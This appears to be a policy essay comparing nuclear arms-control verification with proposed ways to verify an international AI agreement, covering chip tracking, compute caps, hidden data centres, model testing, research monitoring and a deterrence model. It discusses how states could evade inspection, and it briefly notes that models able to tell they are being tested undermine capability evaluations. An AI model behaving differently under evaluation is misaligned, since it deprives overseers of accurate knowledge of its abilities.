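Iraq had also planned to use material that the IAEA knew about. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and build one bomb within months. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found it all in place because Iraq had not yet removed any. Their visits were about six months apart, so Iraq could have done much of the work before the next one. Allied bombing stopped the project in January 1991.

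The IAEA's main reform was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose standard text the board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, research on the nuclear fuel cycle and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit other locations to resolve questions, usually on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, which may reveal enrichment long after the equipment is gone.

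A South Korean case suggests that the Additional Protocol can help bring undeclared nuclear work to light. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea disclosed that some of its scientists had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium four years earlier. The amount was far too small for a bomb, but nobody outside the country had known about the work. Because South Korea came forward itself, the case is better evidence for the protocol's wider duty to declare than for its power to search.

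The protocol still does not let inspectors search a whole country. They need a reason to visit a particular place, and that reason may come from satellite images, trade records or another government's intelligence. The state can still refuse to let them in. Joining the protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 states have it in force, but Egypt, Brazil and Argentina do not, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

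### Checking a rival's missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union had to check each other's missiles because no agency like the IAEA inspected them. For a long time, neither would admit the other's inspectors. SALT I, signed in 1972, relied mainly on satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

This method determined what the treaty could limit. Satellite images can show a missile silo or a submarine under construction but not the number of warheads inside a missile, so the negotiators capped launchers. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile, which the treaty allowed.

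The INF Treaty of 1987 was the first to include extensive on-site inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, checked the lists in person and watched each other destroy 2,692 missiles. American inspectors also lived outside a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on to make the permitted SS-25. Part of the SS-25 closely resembled part of the SS-20, so the treaty allowed inspectors to X-ray departing rail cars to tell which missile was inside.

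The total ban in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty made verification easier, because a single missile was proof of a breach, whereas under a cap inspectors have to count them all. But the inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, Russia denied it, and there were no longer regular inspections that might have settled the dispute. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

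START, signed in 1991, set a standard number of warheads for each type of missile. Every Soviet SS-18, for example, counted as ten warheads regardless of how many it carried. Its successor, New START, in force from 2011, counted the actual warheads on each deployed missile. An inspector could choose one missile at a base and see its front end opened. Covers over the warheads allowed the inspector to count them without seeing their design. Each side could conduct up to 18 inspections a year.

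Bombers were harder to count fairly because their weapons are normally in storage. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, though a B-52 can carry up to 20 cruise missiles, so the official total of 1,550 deployed warheads was partly a convention. The two countries preferred a rough count to an accurate one because they could verify only the rough one.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded that week, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Even if both sides kept to it, the deal would have run out in August.

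Donald Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the limits, and there are no negotiations on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump wants a treaty that includes China. China has little reason to accept a cap, since it has some 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, as the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out. When the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

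In his Arms Control Association editorial, Daryl Kimball asks the nuclear powers to freeze their missile and bomber forces and promise not to add warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have. Satellites could do much to verify the freeze but could not verify the promise about warheads, so the loss of inspections matters most there.

### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

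The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then broke it. Around the time it took effect, the government set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation whose institutes and factories secretly worked on weapons, including anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height, the whole weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it, and the question stayed open for more than a decade. In 1994 *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. By then two senior scientists had defected and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and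 Boris Yeltsin had admitted in 1992 that it existed.

Ken Alibek, one of the defectors and a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed the United States when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. They thought it had just hidden its programme better. A former official has an obvious motive for saying this, and the fear may not have been decisive. But if Alibek is right, the lack of inspection hid the Soviet breach and also deprived the Americans of a way to show Moscow that they were complying.

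It is less clear that inspectors would have caught the Soviet Union. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and its staff can clean the tanks before inspectors arrive. A programme that large would probably have been difficult to hide for so long from inspectors who could interview staff and take samples, but a small one might have gone undetected.

### When inspection is itself a threat

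Rivals seldom agree to inspection, despite its usefulness. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal so much that the other becomes easier to attack. Agreement is possible only if some level of inspection satisfies both sides.

This example simplifies their model. Suppose a treaty would save a country 10 units of military spending, but full inspection would cause a security loss equivalent to 20. If the loss rises in proportion to the amount of inspection, the country will accept no more than half of full inspection. If its rival needs at least 70% to feel safe, they can't reach a deal, even though both want one. Suppose the inspectors then find a less revealing method, which reduces the loss from full inspection to 12. The country can now accept up to 83%, so a deal becomes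 possible. The covers on New START warheads were one such method.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three cases: Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. They estimate that these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

The Soviet Union had reason to fear inspection early in the Cold War. It rejected Dwight Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual aerial inspection, and over the next few years it had very few long-range missiles. Photographs would have shown the United States both how weak the Soviet force was and where to strike it. By 1972 American satellites were taking such photographs anyway, and the Soviet Union had far more missiles, many of them on submarines, so it had much less to lose by letting the United States count its launchers. Iraq's fear of exposure also had some basis.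 Press reports in 1999 said that American intelligence had used the weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, some of which the United States and Britain had bombed in December 1998.

Jeffrey Ding, whose research Hatz summarises, found a similar difficulty even in American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The more complex the technology, the more trust the two sides needed, because they risked revealing secrets when they helped each other.

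The theory has three weaknesses as a general explanation. A government that plans to cheat will also say that inspection threatens its security, so its stated reasons prove little. Analysts also find it hard to measure how much an inspection would reveal, except by seeing whether governments accept it. If they decide afterwards that every failed negotiation involved too much exposure and every successful one little enough, no outcome could disprove the theory. Finally, the theory rests on only three large cases, and in each of them the parties had other reasons for distrust. I find the argument persuasive mainly because it explains the timing of SALT I and why negotiators took such care over warhead covers.

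### Iran after the strikes

Iran is now a severe test of inspection, because two members of the IAEA have bombed sites that the agency was safeguarding. Inspectors left after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. They returned to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran under an agreement reached in Cairo that September, as Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, confirmed in IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. Iran cancelled the agreement in November 2025. Since a second round of strikes began in February 2026, the agency has inspected only the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant.

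The agency's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, records an inspection at Bushehr in September but no access to the bombed sites, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential.

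The biggest gap concerns highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. This contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. Inspectors should verify such material every month, but by November they had not seen it for about 17 months. Since February 2021 they have also had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges, so they do not know how many centrifuges Iran has.

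The IAEA also still does not know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Commercial satellite images have shown vehicles near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

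Refusing to admit inspectors is normally incriminating, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that in nuclear nonproliferation it can justify presuming a violation. Iran's refusal is weaker evidence, because even a country that had hidden nothing would have reason to withhold the location of its surviving uranium from an agency whose members include the states bombing it. Iran told the IAEA in February that normal safeguards would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations", which is close to what Coe and Vaynman would predict. But Iran already had a poor record before it was bombed. It had stopped applying the Additional Protocol four years earlier, and the IAEA's board had found it in non-compliance the day before the strikes began.

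*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board on 19 November that there was no technical obstacle to inspection. That may be true, but the agency cannot promise Iran that nobody will bomb the places its inspectors visit. If inspectors did return, they would not immediately know as much as they used to. If they found less than 440.9 kg, they would have to work out how much the bombing had destroyed or buried before they could say whether Iran had diverted the rest.

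## Checking chips, training runs and research

Inspectors under an AI agreement would begin much as nuclear inspectors do, by finding out what a country has, confirming how it is used and looking for anything undeclared. They would mostly account for chips instead of uranium. They would also have to test finished models and watch for banned research, and nuclear safeguards offer less guidance on those two tasks.

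### The AI counterpart of a significant quantity

For a compute cap, the nearest equivalent to the IAEA's significant quantity of nuclear material is a number of chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip working for one day. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one breach takes:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

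That is 1,000 chips for 29 days, or 16 chips for about five years. (MIRI's draft agreement gives about two years for 16 chips because it assumes the chips run two and a half times as fast.) A developer can save a half-trained model and continue later, so hidden chip-days add up even if the work is interrupted.

The size of cluster worth declaring depends on how long a secret one is likely to stay hidden. If inspectors expect to find any secret cluster within a year, they can ignore those with fewer than about 80 chips, which would need more than a year to break the cap. If a cluster might stay hidden for five years, the threshold falls to 16 chips. These thresholds assume that each cluster works alone. Somebody with ten clusters of 79 chips could link them and break the cap in about five weeks, so inspectors also need to know who owns the smaller clusters.

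The same figure sets the inspection interval. A declared site with 1,000 chips could break the cap between two visits a month apart. If other countries need two weeks to respond, inspectors have to notice the attempt by about the fifteenth day. A declared data centre with 100,000 chips could break the cap in seven hours, which is too fast for visits alone to catch, so inspectors there need a continuous record of what the chips do.

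That record has to be very accurate. In 30 days, 100,000 chips supply 3 million chip-days, and a breach uses only about 1% of them. Under the statistical test described earlier for plutonium plants, inspectors can reliably detect a loss only if it is at least about 3.3 times the typical measurement error. So the typical error in a month's compute accounts could be at most about 0.3%.

A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg every year, but chips get faster:

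| Useful operations per second, per chip | Chip-days for one breach | Time for 1,000 chips | Time for 16 chips | Largest cluster that would need a full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹⁴ | 29,000 | 29 days | 5 years | 79 chips |
| 10¹⁵ | 11,600 | 12 days | 2 years | 31 chips |
| 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2,900 | 3 days | 6 months | 7 chips |

A treaty can avoid constant revision by stating its threshold in operations per second instead of number of chips, but as chips improve, inspectors still have to look for smaller amounts of hardware. A higher cap on total computation makes their work much easier. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them set a strict cap, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Even 10,000 of the slowest chips in the table would need about eight years to reach the 10²⁷ cap.

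### Finding the chips

An inspector's first task is to build a register of chips and their locations. Because few companies make advanced chips, inspectors can track new chips from the factory. They can also watch the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and only three firms make. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors could do this using methods with close nuclear precedents. They would monitor production machines and factory exits, compare purchases of materials with declared output, and watch owners destroy old chips.

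Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is, and Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large data centres and had no power to demand answers.

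Once a register exists, inspectors can choose serial numbers at random and ask the owner to show them those chips. If 1,000 chips were missing from a register of 20.2 million, inspectors would need to check about 46,000 to have a 90% chance of selecting at least one missing chip. If only 79 were missing, they would need to check about 580,000. Random checks can therefore catch a large diversion with relatively few inspections, but they are a poor way to find the smallest cluster that matters under a strict cap.

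In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude that inspectors with access to data centres could visit them, count chips and install cameras without any new technology. A less intrusive method is to locate each chip by having it answer messages from servers at known places. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply within four milliseconds of sending a message, the chip can be no more than 600 km away. Using several servers narrows down the area.

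*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this method as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no basic research. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method works only if each chip keeps secret the digital key it uses to sign its replies. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips protect their keys well enough against a government.

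The American restrictions on chip exports could serve as a trial for verification methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses timing replies in this way, as well as a more intrusive method, asking buyers at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. It argues that starting with exports would let governments learn which methods work before an international agreement depended on them.

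A register mainly reveals where a country's data centres are. Governments may worry that an enemy would use it as a list of targets, but they have accepted a similar risk before. Baker points out that nearly all states disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities to the IAEA, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were.

### Confirming what declared chips are doing

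It is much harder to check what a chip is doing than to check that it is there. A data centre can train a prohibited model or serve permitted ones to customers with the same equipment. In a scheme published in 2025, Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions:

- Did the developer really do the work it declared?
- Does that work comply with the rules?
- Did the declared chips also do something else?
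- Are there other chips that nobody declared?

They propose six layers of verification, and inspectors could in principle use any one of them to answer all four questions. The first uses security features inside the chips. The second and third use separate devices that either intercept the data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The last three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Having several layers gives inspectors a backup if one fails. But a cheat needs to defeat the checks on only one of the four questions, so a system is only about as strong as its checks on the weakest one.

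Inspectors can check declared work by repeating parts of it. While training a model, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records the data used between them. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved copy with the recorded data, and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy. If a tenth of the intervals were false, 30 random checks would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. However, a developer might be able to construct a false record that passes, and researchers are still working on tests for this.

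Repeating the declared work also does not show whether the chips did anything else. To check this, inspectors could compare the total work the chips did, estimated from their power use and other measurements, with the total the developer declared. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are imprecise and suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared work. They designed their scheme for thousands of chips running for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months supply 120,000 chip-days, about four times what is needed to breach a 10²⁴ cap. Their optimism therefore applies to a looser cap than MIRI's. A large data centre could breach MIRI's cap with only 1% of the work it can do in a month.

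Security features inside the chips could allow much more exact checks. A chip could block unapproved basic software and sign a certificate of the code and data it used. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary parts, but Nvidia built them to protect cloud customers from one another. Ansari reports that they do not yet cover work spread over many chips, as frontier training is. Outside researchers have repeatedly defeated similar features in other products. Baker and colleagues also note that a country may not trust chips its rival designed or made, and that most hardware flaws cannot be fixed after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

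Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them purely for security and attach them to existing chips. The most capable versions would still require changes to the networking equipment around the chips. Each chip may also need its own device, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

Scher and Thiergart favour the simpler idea of letting groups of perhaps 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. A group could then answer users' questions, which takes little outside communication, but could not easily join a large training run, in which chips exchange far more data. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code. Ansari is less hopeful, because newer training methods need about a hundredth as much communication. An isolated group of 128 chips could also break a 10²⁴ cap in about seven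 and a half months, so inspectors would still have to monitor each group under a cap that strict.

Software can also classify what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy at recognising AI training across ten model designs, but the data centre operators were not trying to deceive anyone. Nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise what their chips are doing.

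If inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing, its owner can switch it off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort that makes declared chips controllable, since inspectors can fairly easily confirm that a building full of chips has no power. Switching off the data centre also removes the benefit of keeping the chips, which gives governments a reason to pay for better inspection methods.

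This step would expose the most valuable secrets, including model weights, training methods and customers' data. To protect them, Baker and colleagues propose a jointly guarded computer cluster. The inspecting side would supply and protect the chips so that it could trust the result, while the inspected side would control all information leaving the cluster. Ideally, only a short finding would come out, such as whether a training run complied. Like the covers over warheads under New START, the cluster would let inspectors check compliance without seeing secrets, but it would have to protect far more information.

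Ansari argues that governments should not wait for tamper-proof equipment. AI inspectors could instead rely on devices that show signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do. This seems a sensible standard for physical tampering, because even a government would find it hard to alter thousands of chips one at a time without leaving evidence. It protects less well against a flaw introduced at the factory, which would be in every chip.

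### Looking for undeclared chips

Undeclared work can take place on a declared site, as it did in Iraq, so inspectors would compare AI data centres with their plans and look for undeclared rooms as well as undeclared buildings.

Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a large data centre when seen from above. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building would stand out. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size.

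| Chips at the site (H100s) | Power | Visibility from outside | Time to break a 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusual cooling equipment | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Resembles a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign | 10 months |

The number of places to search also rises quickly as the sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as the smallest of these. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors would usually find a site with 10,000 chips if its owner was not hiding it, but that a determined government might hide one with 10,000 to 100,000.

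That limit of 10,000 chips comes from one public study, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better. But about 80 chips are enough to break a 10²⁴ cap in a year, so the agencies would have to do more than 100 times better. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret buildings. This works well for chips made after the agreement begins, but finding older ones depends largely on people and on paperwork such as sales records, bank transfers and building permits.

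People are also the most readily available source of information on secret projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With only 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chances may be much lower. The chances also fall as AI takes over work that used to require a large team.

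An agreement could encourage whistleblowers by protecting and rewarding them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum as well. Interviewing staff, like relying on whistleblowers, needs little new technology, but it can reveal military and commercial secrets unless the parties agree in advance what inspectors may ask.

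A tip is most useful if inspectors can act on it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that member cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right. A similar right in an AI agreement might still deter cheating, but governments may hesitate to accuse each other openly, especially if the accusation could reveal an intelligence source.

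### Testing the models

Inspectors could also test models for signs of a breach. If an agreement has frozen compute and research, models should stop improving, so an unexplained jump in ability suggests that somebody has cheated. Scher lists such tests as a verification method, mainly for agreements that give inspectors little access to training.

Inspectors would first have to confirm they were testing the right model, because a developer could submit a weaker one and keep using the stronger one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests inside a protected area of a chip that also confirms that the model's weights match those in everyday use. They expect basic versions soon, but not ones that would withstand a hostile government. The UK's AI Security Institute has used this kind of protection in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run a test without exposing either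 the model or the questions.

The larger difficulty is that tests can show what a model can do but cannot prove what it can't do. A model that fails to solve a difficult research problem may still have the ability, because the testers may have prompted it badly, given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. Further training might also bring out an ability that the original tests missed. Researchers therefore cannot yet put a reliable upper bound on a model's capability, and models that can tell they are being tested make this harder.

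If a treaty sets a capability ceiling, a model that scores above it is strong evidence that its developer has broken the treaty, but a score below it is only weak evidence of compliance. If the treaty caps compute instead, even a high score does not prove a breach, because nobody can predict accurately how much a given amount of compute, data or research will improve a model. Scher concludes that such results can justify an investigation but cannot establish whether a developer broke the treaty.

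Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem. Uranium particles on a wall show that somebody handled uranium there, but finding none does not prove that the country has no secret plant. Inspectors who weigh a container of plutonium, however, learn roughly the most it could contribute to a bomb, and no test of an AI model gives a comparable upper limit. Tests also don't help with undeclared models.

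### Watching restricted research

A research ban is the hardest limit to verify because developing new ideas can take little equipment. Scher cites a study of the improvements behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. About half of them had taken fewer than eight H100s, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. At the chip speed used above, 10²¹ FLOP takes 29 chip-days and is a thousandth of the compute cap. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

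Small experiments often can't show whether an idea is worth using, however. Many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at scale. A secret team would therefore need much more computing power to test its ideas. If it used a declared cluster, inspectors could notice an unfamiliar training method. This check is among the most useful because it applies when a cheat has most to gain from a large data centre. It would not catch a new method that the team both tests and uses in secret.

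Scher lists 28 measures against banned research, of which five prevent or discourage it rather than verify anything. They fall into four groups:

| Target | Examples | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence gathering, searches under warrant | Mostly established methods |
| Known AI organisations | Resident auditors, signed statements from staff, automatic review of code | Statements are easy to introduce, but code review needs adapting |
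| Declared chips | Reviewing training methods, scanning requests to AI models | Inspectors cannot yet prove that the checks cover everything |
| Spread of dangerous tools | Keeping research-capable models and secret methods secure | Companies can start now, but a determined government could probably still steal them |

Several of these measures have precedents outside arms control. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI agreement could place auditors in the few companies most capable of building more advanced AI. It could also require several employees from different departments to state regularly that no banned work was under way, much as American chief executives must personally certify their companies' accounts. Such statements would be easy to collect but would not stop a well-organised conspiracy.

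The number of people involved is a modest source of hope. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, though the figure could be as low as thousands or as high as tens of millions, depending on whom one includes. He also expects a criminal ban to reduce effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, since most companies and investors obey the law, though he calls this speculative. Even if he is right, the remaining effort could be dangerous if concentrated in one well-funded government project.

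AI systems that can do the research themselves would remove much of this advantage. A secret project would need few human experts who might reveal it, and could run as many copies of its AI researcher as its chips allowed. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Inspectors could scan the requests people send to AI models on declared chips, or allow those chips to run only approved models. Approval would depend on showing that a model could not do banned research, but no one has proven an upper bound on what a model can do.

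Monitoring AIs that do research raises fewer objections than monitoring human researchers. Recording what scientists type, searching their homes and reviewing their papers before publication could expose their private lives, unpublished ideas and commercial secrets. A government could also use these powers against political opponents or ordinary academics. Automated review could limit the intrusion if it reported only suspected violations, but inspectors would then need to trust the reviewing system.

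### How long the missing methods would take

The main surveys broadly agree on what is ready, though they cover different tasks and give different kinds of estimate.

| Survey | Ready now or with little preparation | Not ready | Time scale or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspection of data centres | Most of the methods they examine | Years of research for most, but under two years to design and test one add-on device |
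| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Chip features, network devices and sensors | Probably open to evasion until researchers solve a list of problems |
| Ansari | Inspections, power monitoring, cloud companies' records, export controls | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, built-in off-switches | 18 months to four years of development, then four years to spread widely |
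| Scher | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence, staff statements | Checking what chips are doing | Significant research first |

Ansari's two periods add up to between five and a half and eight years, so a programme that started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Much of the delay comes from waiting for new chips to replace old ones, which is why Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a device that engineers could attach to chips already in use. Their estimate of less than two years covers designing and testing the device, but not fitting it to millions of chips.

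Delay could also make the approach less effective. Ansari warns that hardware controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that China is investing heavily to end its reliance on them. If China succeeds before the new features are in place, no one may be able to require them. For an agreement needed sooner, Scher and Thiergart mainly advise letting inspectors into the buildings, since physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet.

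### Whether preparation could make the problem manageable

In a 2023 study, Baker asked whether these difficulties are greater than those governments have already overcome in nuclear arms control. Baker counts a difficulty as manageable if some nuclear verification system was accepted and worked despite one at least as great. The study concludes that checking very large training runs could become manageable in this sense if governments prepared secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and if they set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could extend quickly later.

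The second preparation, drawn from the IAEA's history, is to give an early AI inspectorate broad legal powers, even if it uses few of them at first. The IAEA's first safeguards system covered only research and experimental reactors, and governments of the time would have rejected short-notice inspections as a breach of sovereignty. After the discoveries in Iraq, the agency quickly began to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples, but powers that needed each country's approval took years longer.

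Baker's evidence that the strongest nuclear verification systems work is encouraging but limited. None had a known major failure, and the sensors that monitor for nuclear tests detected all six of North Korea's. But few governments have tried to cheat under these systems. In the American-Soviet treaties, neither side is widely thought to have attempted the most serious violation, building far more long-range weapons than allowed.

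The argument about cost depends heavily on how large a cluster must be to matter. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish centre for research on nuclear disarmament. There are at most about as many data centres above 10 megawatts as there are facilities under IAEA verification, so inspecting them at the same rate would be a similar amount of work. Inspecting every data centre above 0.1 megawatts at that rate would take roughly 23,000 to 69,000 visits a year. Baker's comparison therefore supports an agreement on the largest data centres much better than one with a very low cap.

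Some differences between AI and nuclear technology also make Baker's conclusion harder to apply to AI. A chip gives off heat while it is working but leaves behind nothing comparable to uranium dust. Inspectors who arrive after a secret training run has ended must rely on records and witnesses. They might find the chips but be unable to prove how they were used.

Nuclear material accounting works because removing plutonium leaves a shortfall in the inventory. A developer can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so nothing is missing. Counting chips avoids this problem during training, since nobody can copy a chip, but it does not reveal how many copies of the finished model exist. Inspectors who find diverted plutonium can put it back under seal, but if they find an illegal model, they cannot be sure they have found every copy, so they need to catch the training run before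 it ends.

Baker deliberately confined the argument to training on thousands of specialised chips, so the difficulty of monitoring research limits what successful verification of that training would achieve but does not refute the argument. A country that secretly discovers a better way to enrich uranium still needs uranium and a plant, and the amount of material in a bomb changes little. A better training method, by contrast, reduces the number of chips that the next violator needs. A discovery made with eight chips could therefore make a much larger inspection system less effective, even if inspectors counted every declared chip correctly.

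## Calculating how much monitoring is enough and how long it lasts

Inspectors will miss some breaches, so the parties to an AI pause need to know how good inspection must be to make cheating unattractive, and whether they would pay for it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works this out for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, that agree to stop improving AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Using values invented for illustration, it finds that an agreement can stop being worth keeping even if nobody has cheated.

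### What each outcome is worth

Gan gives both countries the same values, in the order of a prisoner's dilemma:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both refrain | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These figures come from simpler assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at 4, and the two share control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each has a 90% chance of surviving with half the control, so the outcome is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each. A successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

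Refraining together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing. Of this, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower spending.

### The monitoring that deters and the monitoring countries will buy

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if one country were cheating. With a response window of w months, they catch the cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own programme and both race, which leaves the cheat with 1.0. If the finding comes too late, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating does not pay as long as:

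3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w = 0.383 / w

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, so w = 12 and m has to be at least 0.032.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because both countries must consent to it. It lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. The minimum that works, 0.032, is below this limit, so an agreement is possible. At that minimum, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, more than half the gain, and leaves it with 1.64.

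### Why a 32% chance of detection can deter

At that level, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, and would have only a 32% chance of finding it within the 12-month window. This is enough because a successful breakout gains 0.7 relative to complying, while a cheat caught in time loses 1.5. A 68% chance of gaining 0.7 balances a 32% chance of losing 1.5.

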